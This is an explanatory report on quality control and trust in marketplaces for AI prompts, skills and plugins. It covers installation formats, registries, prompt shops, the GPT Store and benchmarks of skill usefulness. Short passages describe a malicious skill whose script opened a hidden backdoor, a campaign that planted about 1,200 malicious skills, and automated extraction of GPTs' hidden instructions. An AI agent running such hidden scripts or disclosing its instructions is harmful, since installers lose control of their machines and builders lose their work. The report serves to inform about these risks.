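# Quality control and trust in community marketplaces for AI prompts, skills and plugins

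## What these marketplaces offer and how an item is installed

A community marketplace for AI prompts, skills and plugins is a website or catalogue where anyone can publish material that other people install into their own AI systems. The material ranges from a paragraph of text to a bundle of working programs. Supply has grown very fast, especially of skills, which are folders of written instructions for AI agents. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single catalogue, SkillsMP, held more than 4 million skill files in November 2026, about thirteen months after the format appeared. Most publishers are strangers to the people who install their work, so installers need to find out whether an item is safe, whether it works, and whether it comes from the named publisher.

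### The kinds of item

A language model by itself only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using files, websites and other software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of an agent sending an email that a model by itself could only draft. A *harness*, such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenClaw, is the program that runs the model as an agent and gives it tools. Most marketplace items plug into a harness.

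The simplest item is a *prompt*, text that a person gives a model to make it do a task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt templates as static fragments, with no rule for when they apply and no interface that a program could call. In an ordinary chat window, a prompt can do little more than steer the conversation, but in an agent it can trigger any action the agent is able to take. To make a *custom chatbot*, somebody writes standing instructions for a chatbot on an AI company's site, where other people talk to it.

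A *skill* is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. An *MCP server* is a program that gives an agent tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. Stein's examples include servers for finding tickets on Ticketmaster and for sending cryptocurrency. A *plugin* is an installable bundle that can include skills, commands, automatic triggers and MCP servers.

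Where an item's code runs matters a lot to the installer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, point out that custom chatbots run on the company's servers, while a skill's scripts run on the installer's own machine, typically with the full rights of the installer's account. MCP code can run remotely or locally. The paper describes it as running on separately administered servers, but Agent Plugins, a packaging standard from August 2026, also provides for MCP servers that the harness starts as programs on the installer's machine.

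| Item | What the installer gets | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text | In the model's conversation | Whatever the model could already reach |
| Custom chatbot | Access to a hosted chatbot | The AI company's servers | What the user types, uploads or connects |
| Skill | A folder of instructions, often with scripts | Instructions in the conversation, scripts on the installer's machine | Usually anything the user's account can open |
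| Remote MCP server | An address | Somebody else's server | What the agent sends it, plus any account the user connects |
| Local MCP server | A program | The installer's machine | Usually anything the user's account can open |
| Plugin | A bundle of the above | Wherever its parts run | Everything its parts can reach |

In *After the Party*, a study of the skill marketplace ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang (2026) stress that the same skill text can have different powers in different harnesses, because the harness determines which tools the agent may use. They also searched 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. They found at least one sign in 85% of the skills, with signs of shell commands in 58% and of network access in 57%. A matching phrase doesn't prove that a skill performs the action, but requests for broad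 access are so common on ClawHub that they are very weak evidence of a problem.

### One skill, from publication to use

Suppose a bookkeeper, Ines, works out a good way to rename scanned invoices by date and supplier, and turns it into a skill called invoice-renamer. The skill's folder contains a SKILL.md file, a list of common suppliers and a short script that extracts the date from a PDF.

Agent Skills' *Specification* sets few requirements for a skill. SKILL.md must open with a block of metadata, in which only the name and description are compulsory. The name can have up to 64 characters (lower-case letters, digits and hyphens) and must match the folder's name. The description, up to 1,024 characters, covers what the skill does and when to use it. Ines writes: "Renames PDF invoices by date and supplier. Use when the user wants to sort or rename invoices." Optional fields cover the licence,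 the software the skill needs, and the tools it is pre-approved to use, though this last field is experimental and support for it varies between harnesses. The instructions after the metadata can take any form. There is no dedicated author field. Ines can put a name in a free-form metadata field, but anyone else could enter Ines's name there too.

Ines then publishes the skill on ClawHub with one command, giving a version number and a note on what changed. ClawHub asks publishers to declare beforehand which tools and permissions a skill needs. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes the resulting listing, which shows the owner, the files, the version history, counts of downloads, installs and stars, and the outcome of the site's automated checks. A published version cannot be changed, so if Ines finds a mistake, she releases the fix as a new version.

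A user can find a skill by typing something like "rename invoices" into the search box, or can leave the search to an agent. Drew's *How OpenClaw Learns New Things* describes OpenClaw searching ClawHub for skills in this way. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on one small job, a Python script to total sales from an Excel file and chart them. Typing the full request into ClawHub's search returned nothing, and separate keywords returned separate lists. They then had Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model, do the searching. Over three runs it recommended 11 different skills. Several did the same thing, and one explicitly excluded jobs that end in a standalone Python script. A single task can't establish how well agents choose. But when an agent chooses, it may be that nobody looks at the stars, scan results and publisher's name on the listing page. Chen and colleagues went on to design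 a better selection procedure, but they concede that it doesn't consider security at any step.

To install a skill, Tom copies its folder to where the harness looks for skills, either by hand or with a command-line tool. For Claude Code, according to SkillsMP, that can be a personal directory that serves all of his projects or a directory inside one project. His colleagues receive the project directory along with the project's other files, so one person can install a skill for a whole team. Although skills are supposed to share a single format, *@skills* (2026) lists 54 different directories across 75 agents. OpenClaw records where each item it installs came from, so that updates come from the same package. A folder copied by hand has no such record.

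Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how an agent reads a skill in stages. When Tom starts the harness, it places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before Tom's first message. This takes about 100 tokens (fragments of words) per skill. Tom then asks for help with the invoices. The model matches this request to Ines's description and reads the full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping below 5,000 tokens. It may then read the supplier list or run the script, if the instructions call for it. Tom can therefore keep dozens of skills installed without filling the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at a time.

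The model judges whether to load a skill, and *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) notes that no compiler or type checker verifies that judgement. A vague description can leave a good skill unread, with no error message. Jiang and colleagues formalise what a skill should contain as $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. $C$ takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it doesn't; $\pi$ is the policy that picks the next action; $T$ determines when the job is finished; and $R$ is the interface, meaning a name, parameters and return values. The compulsory fields of SKILL.md supply only the name and an English sentence that stands in for $C$. The other elements appear only if the publisher describes them in free prose.

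Scripts raise a different worry because they can run on Tom's machine when neither Tom nor the model has read them. In Anthropic's own example, Claude runs a bundled script on a PDF without loading the script into its context, which saves tokens. Unless the harness confines it in a sandbox, Ines's script can open the invoices and anything else that Tom can open. At launch, Anthropic advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, starting with the files in the folder. It is reasonable to ask users to audit the instructions. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured 11,497 software-engineering skills and found an average SKILL.md of 2,078 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words. Auditing the scripts, however, requires someone who can read code.

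### Who controls the files

Ines used a registry, a marketplace where people publish items under its naming system and rules. ClawHub is the main registry for skills, and MCP servers have an official registry. Because ClawHub stores each version itself, it can keep old versions unchanged and hold or block a release.

An index, by contrast, lists items stored elsewhere, usually on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and has no control over them. SkillsMP regularly scrapes public repositories and leaves out those with fewer than two stars. Ines's work could be listed there even if she has never heard of the site. At skills.sh, an index run by the web-hosting company Vercel, a skill appears once people install it through a particular command-line tool. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* calls the site "a leaderboard, not a registry", while Anthropic, introducing an interview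 with the Vercel executive who built it, calls it a registry, so readers can't rely on a site's label to tell them who holds the files.

Because of this lack of control, a listing can outlast its repository. Cao and colleagues gathered 13,564 relevant skills from four marketplaces and had to drop 2,067 of them, about 15%, because their repositories were gone. Measures of popularity also differ between sites. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 listings, uses stars for SkillsMP and downloads for ClawHub because those are the numbers the two sites provide.

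People often distribute plugins in a simpler way, through a list in a Git repository (Git is the usual system for tracking versions of code). For Claude Code, the list is a single file that gives each plugin's name, version and description, in a format that SchemaStore documents. The repository's maintainer decides what goes on the list. The developers of Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, distribute it this way, but they treat the list entries as a convenience that points to released versions and keep the signed source release as the canonical one. Anybody can start a list, with one plugin or hundreds, so such lists are hard to count.

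AI companies also curate their own directories. Anthropic has one for Claude, and Vercel was among the first companies to build a skill for it. *@skills* counts 958 skills that 21 major providers publish for their own products, which gives a rough idea of how much official material exists, though not of the size of any one directory.

| Where | Kind | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Registry | 33,399 skills | 20 March 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
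| ClawHub | Registry | 65,175 | 22 June 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | Registry | 68,096 | 14 July 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | Registry | Over 85,000 | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| skills.rest | Index | 25,187 skills | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Index | 73,193 skills | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Index | Over 4 million files | November 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
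| skills.sh | Index | Over 45,000 skills | Undated | Vercel |
| Public GitHub | Source for the indexes | 3,797,117 files | July 2026 | Destefanis and colleagues |
| GitHub and Smithery | Public MCP tools | 177,436 tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | Stein |

The counts in the millions include many duplicates. Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of the SKILL.md files on GitHub were byte-for-byte copies of another, because developers reuse skills by copying folders between repositories. That leaves about 1.9 million distinct texts. Only 6.3% of the software-engineering skills in Cao and colleagues' collection appeared in more than one of the four marketplaces, so a check at one site covers little of what the others list.

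### How the market got here

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside plugins in 2023 and then to custom chatbots. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 755,297 of these chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. The chatbots stayed on the company's servers.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, let outside developers connect agents to almost anything, and they often added features before the AI companies did. Stein cites an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added the same feature to their own products. The tools also became more consequential, as those that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% of usage to 65% by February 2026, measured by downloads. By then AI assistance was detectable in 62% of new MCP servers, up from 6% a year earlier, so the work of writing a server no longer limited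 supply much.

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, went viral in early 2026, along with its skill marketplace, ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang found that 63% of the skills visible on ClawHub in June dated from March and April. During the same rush, a campaign called ClawHavoc got nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major marketplace, according to Jiang and colleagues. New listings fell sharply after March, though the total kept rising.

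Plugins remained awkward to share. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), each harness required its own manifest, the file that describes the package, even if the skill and server inside the plugin were identical. On 6 August 2026, maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0 to fix this problem, and Google joined them the same day. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting it at launch, but not Claude Code.

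Under the standard, a plugin is a directory with a manifest called plugin.json at the top. The manifest's only required fields are the plugin's name and the version of the standard it follows. Skills go in a folder called skills and MCP servers go in a file called mcp.json, and the manifest cannot change these locations. Version 1 covers only skills and MCP servers. It leaves out commands and hooks (actions that run automatically on some event) because harnesses still handle them too differently. A harness can support them by defining its own directory within the plugin, which other harnesses ignore. The fixed locations make a plugin easier to inspect, but the harness-specific directories make it harder, since the same plugin can do more in one harness than in another.

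The standard sets few safety requirements. A harness must refuse any package path that leads outside the plugin's folder, but according to the document these rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess". The author field is optional, and a harness must not reject a plugin merely because the author's email or the repository address is malformed. An entry for a remote MCP server can be little more than an address, so the operator can change what the server does without changing any file in the plugin.

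Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, list the omissions: no install mechanism, no distribution protocol, no permission model, no sandboxing requirement, and no verification of trust or provenance. They defend these omissions on the grounds that an editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That argument seems correct for approval screens and company policy. It is weaker for provenance, the verifiable evidence of who made an item and from what source, because a signature means the same thing in an editor as on a command line. All of these jobs now fall to the marketplaces and the harnesses, each by its own rules.

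### Safe, effective, authentic

The answers to the three questions can easily differ for the same item. Liu and colleagues found a skill named math-calculator that was described as a tool for arithmetic, but its script also opened a hidden connection that gave an outsider control of the machine. Someone who tested it on a few sums might well have found nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues had a different problem when they were recommended Anthropic's own spreadsheet skill. There was little reason to doubt its maker or to fear harm from it, but it wasn't meant for the job.

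Copies are the trickiest case. A faithful copy of Ines's skill in a stranger's repository is as safe and useful today as the original, but Tom has no idea who will write the next version. It is also hard to tell at a glance whether a copy is faithful, because two folders with identical instructions can hold different scripts. Destefanis and colleagues matched only SKILL.md files, which would miss that difference.

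Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a shirt, by inspecting it before they pay. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, once they use it. They often can't judge a credence good even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example, because few drivers know whether a part needed replacing.

A skill is a bit of each. Tom can read the description and the instructions beforehand. Using the skill will tell him only partly whether it helps, because the model might have named the invoices just as neatly without it, and he has no second run to compare. Safety is harder to judge, since a script that renames the invoices and also sends them to a stranger leaves the same tidy folder as one that only renames them. Authenticity is also hard to judge, because a false name on a listing looks exactly like a true one, unless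 the marketplace lets Tom check it before the install. Tom may well give the skill five stars based on the file names alone.

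## Prompt shops and custom chatbot stores

Prompts are awkward to sell because buyers who see the whole prompt can copy it without paying, but if it is hidden they have nothing to judge. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962. PromptBase, a shop for prompts, shows buyers sample outputs instead of the prompt itself. FlowGPT started as a community where people shared prompts for free. OpenAI's GPT Store lets people use custom chatbots without seeing the instructions behind them.

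### Buying a prompt by its samples

According to *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026), PromptBase has more than 500,000 users and more than 310,000 prompts, priced from $2.99 to $29.99 each. *Online Prompt Pricing based on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Hierarchical Stackelberg Game* (2024) had reported a top price of $6.99 and tens of thousands of users. Sellers set their own prices. They sell templates with gaps in square brackets for the buyer to fill in, for example by typing "koala" into a long description of a tiny 3D icon. Buyers also get a guide by the seller, a licence for commercial use, a way to chat with the seller, and any later updates.

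Sellers will naturally choose flattering samples. PromptBase's *Prompt Submission Guidelines* limit this by requiring raw output, without cropping, filters or added text. Samples must also vary, so a seller can't submit nine videos of hot dogs for a prompt sold as food photography. For some models, the seller must also link to the original output, and the prompt and picture there must match the submission exactly, which makes it hard to advertise one prompt with pictures from another. Staff then run the prompt and refuse it if they can't get something close to the samples.

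This checks fairly well that the listing is honest, but less well that the prompt is useful. The seller supplies the filled-in version that staff run, so a template that draws koalas well but fails on bicycles could pass. PromptBase says it has reviewed tens of thousands of prompts, a figure that is either old or hard to reconcile with a catalogue of 310,000. Samples are also better evidence of quality for pictures than for text, because anyone can see whether they like an icon, but a sample business plan can read well and still be wrong.

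A good sample may reveal the prompt. PromptBase refuses any prompt that a user could quickly reproduce from its title or samples, such as "a video of a [dog]". It also refuses prompts that bypass a model's rules and prompts that could do harm, including those for chatbots that give medical advice. More recently, after customers complained, it began to refuse prompts that look mass-generated with AI.

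After the sale, buyers can read and add to public reviews, and they can claim a full refund if the prompt doesn't work as advertised. PromptBase promises refunds with "no questions asked", but it asks buyers to describe the problem and provide examples of the outputs. Buyers who get a refund still have the text, since they can't return a prompt they have already read.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

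The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how hidden quality can ruin a market even when buyers and sellers would both gain from trading. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a shop are worth $8 each to a buyer, the other half are worth nothing, and buyers can't tell them apart. The average prompt is worth $4, so buyers offer at most that. Sellers of good prompts need $5 a copy to make the work worthwhile, so they leave. Once buyers find out that only worthless prompts remain, their offers fall to zero. Good prompts then go unsold, even though a sale at $6 would leave both sides better off.

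A shop can prevent this without catching every bad prompt. If a share q of the prompts are good, buyers offer 8q dollars. Good authors stay as long as the offer is at least $5, so q must be at least 62.5%. If a shop has 100 prompts, 50 of them good, and reviewers remove 20 bad ones and no good ones, then 50 of the remaining 80 are good, which is exactly 62.5% and brings the offer to $5.

Refunds can have the same effect as removing bad prompts. Suppose the shop removes nothing, but buyers get their money back on 40% of the bad prompts. They then pay for all the good prompts and 60% of the bad ones, or 80% of what they buy. If a prompt is worth $4 on average, the shop can charge $4 ÷ 0.8 = $5. This works only if buyers can tell that a prompt is bad, which they usually can when it produces a picture but often can't when it produces legal or financial text.

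Akerlof's model also doesn't capture one difference between prompts and cars. An owner who turns down $4 for a good car still has a car to drive, but a prompt's author can sell another copy at no extra cost, so a low price beats no sale. In February 2026, PromptBase announced a subscription that relies on this. Buyers pay $14 or $19 a month for ten downloads, and the author gets $1 for each. By default, the subscription includes prompts that are more than 60 days old, cost no more than $6.99, and haven't sold in the past 60 days. An author may accept $1 for an old prompt but decline to spend a weekend writing another. Low prices would therefore reduce quality gradually, as authors put less care into new prompts while the old ones stay on sale.

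Reputation also helps. Akerlof's simplest case has no repeat dealing, but a satisfied prompt buyer can return to the same seller, and *Online Prompt Pricing* notes that buyers prefer sellers with good reputations and high sales. This gives established sellers a reason to maintain their standards, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage because buyers can't tell a newcomer's first good prompt from anyone else's. PromptBase has grown, whereas Akerlof's basic model predicts collapse. That growth is weak evidence about the quality of a typical prompt, though, and PromptBase told sellers that most of them have prompts that attract views but few sales.

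Free items have no price that can fall. Ines wrote invoice-renamer for her own use and loses nothing by sharing it, so having many bad skills around doesn't drive her out. They waste users' time instead. Suppose that trying a free item takes a few minutes, worth $1, and that a good one is again worth $8. Trying one at random then makes sense only if more than one in eight is good. If fewer are good, users stop looking, and authors who share for recognition lose their audience. This calculation also assumes that users can recognize a good item once they have tried it. A price of zero also doesn't deter publishers who profit by harming the people who install their work.

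### FlowGPT and the GPT Store

FlowGPT opened in February 2023 for sharing prompts and soon moved to hosting chatbots built from them. *FlowGPT Exploring Domains, Output Modalities, and Goals of Community Generated AI Chatbots* (2024) reports that users could comment on chatbots, follow them, and pay for some with a virtual currency called Flux. In March 2024, The Express Tribune described recommendations by trending category, thumbs-up votes and tips for creators. Moderation depended heavily on complaints. According to kinghacks365's *FlowGPT is the wild west of GenAI apps* (2024), a repost of a TechCrunch article, users could report an offending app to a community manager, and several apps gave instructions for making deepfake nudes.

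FlowGPT has since changed its business. Enterprise DNA's *FlowGPT* (2026), a directory entry from June, describes a site for chatting with more than a million AI characters, including romantic ones. Tools for Humans' *FlowGPT review* still mentions votes, tips and shared prompts, so the older features may survive, but people who want prompts for work are no longer the obvious customers. AIPRM, which is closer to the original idea, is a free library with about 5,400 prompts and, by its own count, over two million users.

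OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024, two months after it introduced custom chatbots, which it calls GPTs. Users had already made more than 3 million of them. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI promised a leaderboard, featured picks, human and automated review, and payments to US builders based on how much people used their GPTs. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) found that the leaderboard kept displaying the top 16 GPTs in each category, each with over 100,000 conversations, and that this exposure brought them still more.

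OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* sets out the current rules. Builders may have to verify their name through billing details, or their website by proving they own the domain. OpenAI may run automatic checks before a GPT goes public, and a builder whose GPT fails can sometimes appeal. The public page can show a description, ratings and the builder's profile. Users can't open the GPT's settings, but they can try it on their own task, which tells them more than a seller's samples would.

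| | PromptBase | FlowGPT | GPT Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Prompt templates | Chatbots and characters, originally prompts | Custom chatbots |
| Price | Per prompt, or by subscription | Mostly free, with tokens and tips | No charge per chatbot |
| Preview | Sample outputs | A conversation | A conversation |
| Feedback | Ratings and reviews | Votes and comments | Ratings on some pages |
| Moderation | Staff test each prompt before listing | User reports, as of 2024 | Automatic checks and user reports |
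| State in December 2026 | Open | Open, mainly for character chat | About to close |

### What researchers found in the GPT Store

Most of the research on custom chatbots dates from 2024 and 2025, so it is a historical record of how a large company's store performed. In the largest of these studies, which Liu and colleagues cite, Shen and colleagues examined 755,297 GPTs and identified 2,051 that broke OpenAI's policies, or about one in 370, though they may have missed others.

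Such a low rate is compatible with the store's early bad press, because it still left 2,051 violations, and a reporter could find many of them by searching. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* summarises a TechCrunch survey that found numerous apparent violations. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 GPTs with a broad range of functions. Its examples of violations include a gambling helper named Slot Machine Scout. The paper also reports a conversation count that rose suspiciously fast, perhaps because of bots.

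Failures to disclose data collection were far more common. Some GPTs use *actions*, which are builder-defined connections to outside services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) gathered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 actions, and used a language model to compare the data each action collected with its privacy policy. Nearly half of the actions collected five or more items of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Some asked for passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. Only 5.8% of the actions clearly disclosed what they collected. The exact percentage depends on how accurately the language model interpreted the policies, but only a very large error would change the finding that most actions lacked clear disclosure.

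OpenAI required any GPT with actions to link to a privacy policy, but *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) points out that the company didn't review the policies' content. Of the 109 outside domains it studied, 92 had a policy that could be opened, and one GPT's link was a placeholder address that the builder had never replaced. Together, the two studies suggest that the rule's main effect was to get builders to add links. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* still warns users that the company doesn't audit how outside services use their data.

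All of this research concerns conduct. A GPT could obey every rule, collect no data, and still do no better than ordinary ChatGPT.

### Copying and the reward for quality

Writing a prompt carefully pays only if other people can't immediately sell it as their own. PromptBase uses AI to compare every new prompt with those already on the site, and it bans users who upload somebody else's. It also forbids sellers from taking prompts from social media or systematically recreating other sellers' work. However, it concedes that it can't check the source of every submission, and the comparison doesn't cover copies that buyers post on other sites.

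GPT builders face a different problem, which is that a user may be able to get the model to repeat its hidden instructions, since it needs them in order to follow them. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) tested this on 10,000 GPTs, both popular and obscure, drawn from a list of 100,000. Trying it on that scale took little labour, because a program opened each GPT, sent a request intended to draw out its instructions, and saved the reply. A rival who obtains the instructions this way can publish much the same chatbot under a new name. A builder who expects that has less reason to spend weeks refining them, although it is hard to say how many builders put in less work for this reason.

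Builders gained little in any case. In *Deleting my GPTs*, SeanMcP describes removing every GPT he had built. He complains that OpenAI offered a "questionably-accurate conversation count" and almost no other usage data, and that the hoped-for market never appeared. This is one builder's experience, but the lack of data must have affected others. OpenAI doesn't let builders read users' conversations, which protects users' privacy but also means that the builder of a GPT may never see its mistakes.

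### When the model changes

A prompt can also lose its value even if its text doesn't change. PromptBase requires a seller's proof to come from the same model version as the listing, because different versions can give very different results. On FlowGPT in 2024, many prompts broke when a user switched away from the default model, either because the new model lacked a needed ability or because its filters blocked the request. A better model can be just as bad for a seller if it gives equally good results from a plain request.

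When OpenAI withdraws a model, it moves the affected GPTs to a similar one, often without giving their builders a say. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from both ordinary chats and GPTs on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Ratings given before such a switch are for a GPT that ran on a different model. In *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that after GPT-5.6 arrived, a GPT stopped reusing information it had fetched in the previous turn. PromptBase's buyers are entitled to updates, but sellers have little reason to rework a prompt that has stopped selling.

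OpenAI is retiring GPTs. According to its help pages, the standard date for Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026, with some extensions to February 2027, and the change will reach every ChatGPT plan. Komando (2026), in *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems*, gives 11 December for custom GPTs generally. Personal accounts already can't publish new GPTs. Builders can convert a GPT into a plugin once OpenAI gives them the option, but its actions and chosen model don't carry over, so a GPT that relied on an outside service may be less capable as a plugin.

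People who only use a GPT can't convert it. They have to wait for its builder, and OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that access to a public GPT doesn't guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it. Google is retiring its custom chatbots, called Gems, and automatically converts them to skills. A Gem that someone else shared is switched off at first, and the recipient has to review and accept it before it will run.

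## Testing whether an item improves results

PromptBase's staff check that a prompt can produce something close to its samples, but not whether a plain request would have worked just as well. Testing that requires running the same job with and without the item. Researchers have been doing this for skills since early 2026, and their results range from large gains to almost none.

### The paired test

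Suppose Tom wants to know whether Ines's invoice-renamer is worth keeping. He collects 20 folders of scanned invoices and writes down the correct file names for each. He gives every folder to his agent twice, once with the skill installed and once without, starting from a fresh copy each time. A small program compares the new file names with his list, and a run passes only if they all match. If 17 runs pass with the skill and 14 without it, the pass rate is 85% with the skill and 70% without.

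The difference of 15 percentage points is the skill's *downstream utility*. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, define it as the average pass rate with the skill minus the average without it. For $m$ tasks, that is

$$U = \frac{(a_1 - b_1) + (a_2 - b_2) + \dots + (a_m - b_m)}{m}$$

Here $a_1$ is the share of runs on the first task that pass with the skill, $b_1$ is the share that pass without it, and so on for the other tasks. All the runs use the same configuration, meaning one model in one harness. Because the tasks and configuration are fixed, the difference can't come from easier tasks or a better model.

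Luck can still produce a difference between the two runs, because an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose 12 of Tom's folders passed both with and without the skill, one failed both times, five passed only with the skill, and two passed only without it. Only the seven folders with differing results help him judge whether the skill made a difference. A fair coin tossed seven times splits 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time, so Tom has very little evidence that the skill helps.

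The measure also omits benefits such as speed, so a skill that gets Tom the same file names in half the time has a downstream utility of zero.

### Hand-picked skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of this kind. Its latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, selected from 400 submissions. Each task has an isolated computing environment, instructions written by a person, one or more skills, and a hidden program that scores the result. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find them by their descriptions, as Tom's agent does. The team ran each of 18 configurations on every task three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs.

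With skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved. In the OpenHands harness, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 points and GLM 5.1 gained 25.7.

In one task, agents had to use US river measurements to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and explained how to fit it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

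| Field | Gain (points) | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
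| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models gain less in software and mathematics because their training already covered those fields well. This is plausible, but the exact order of the fields means little because each had so few tasks.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest loss was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in the 54 runs each task had per condition. The team read through these runs and found that some skills had led agents to use heavy methods they couldn't finish or debug. Very long skills also helped little. The longest group gained 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 and 21.5 for the two shortest groups, although the longest group covers only five tasks.

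These results are for unusually good skills. The team scored public skills for quality out of 12 and chose the benchmark's skills from the top quarter. The chosen skills average 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The team also rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The 16.6-point gain is therefore an estimate of how much a good skill adds on a task that calls for one. A skill picked at random from a marketplace will probably add less.

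### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether agents can write useful skills for themselves on demand, which would make marketplaces matter much less. One agent studied each task and wrote skills for it, and a fresh agent then used them. Scores were lower than with no skills at all, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

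The experiment's design probably accounts for some of this. The team audited 12 runs from the Codex and Gemini group, and in 10 of them the second agent never opened or mentioned the new skills, so the skills are unlikely to have lowered the score in those runs. In another case, a generated skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agents that relied on it failed. The team later changed the scoring program to accept millimetres as well.

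*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found no effect, positive or negative, from skills that agents wrote themselves. On 12 kinds of investment-management task, agents averaged 0.366 out of 1 without skills and 0.371 with self-written skills, which roughly doubled the number of tokens used. Skills written by people raised the average to 0.528, but part of that gain comes from software rather than instructions, because those skills included tested programs for the calculations that the agents otherwise lacked. Bek and colleagues also note that an earlier version of *SkillsBench* found no average benefit from self-written skills. Whether such skills do harm is uncertain.

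### Public software skills

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered only software engineering and started from skills that were already public. Its March version tested 49 skills on about 565 tasks and found an average gain of 1.2 points. Seven skills raised the pass rate, three lowered it, and 39 made no difference.

The October version is larger, and its results are even less favourable. It has 98 skills with ten tasks each. The team ran every task in four configurations, once with the skill and once without in each, for 3,920 pairs of runs. On average, runs passed 76.6% of automated checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. By the team's statistical test, four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect.

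The verdicts on individual skills deserve some caution, because each rests on only ten tasks. The significance test takes the ten differences between the scores with and without the skill. If the skill did nothing, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs in all 1,024 possible ways and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. A skill that changes the score on only five tasks can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if it helps on all five, because two of the 32 ways to flip those signs, or 6.25%, give an average as extreme. One skill for running tests, vitest-unit-testing, raised scores by 10.1 points on average but still counts as ineffective.

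Luck can also produce false positives. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, a 5% threshold could still flag about five of them, and the study flagged six. Two of the six are convincing because their effects are large and similar in every configuration. The viper-configuration skill gained 17.7 points on average, and asyncio-patterns lost 17.0.

Viper is a standard library for handling a program's settings. Without the skill, agents used Viper in 20 of 40 runs and otherwise tended to write fragile substitutes. With the skill, they used it in all 40. The github-actions-templates skill is an example of harm. One task named the folder where the agent should save four files, but the skill contained a very similar template with a different folder. The agent followed the template, and 14 of the 16 checks failed because the files were in the wrong folder.

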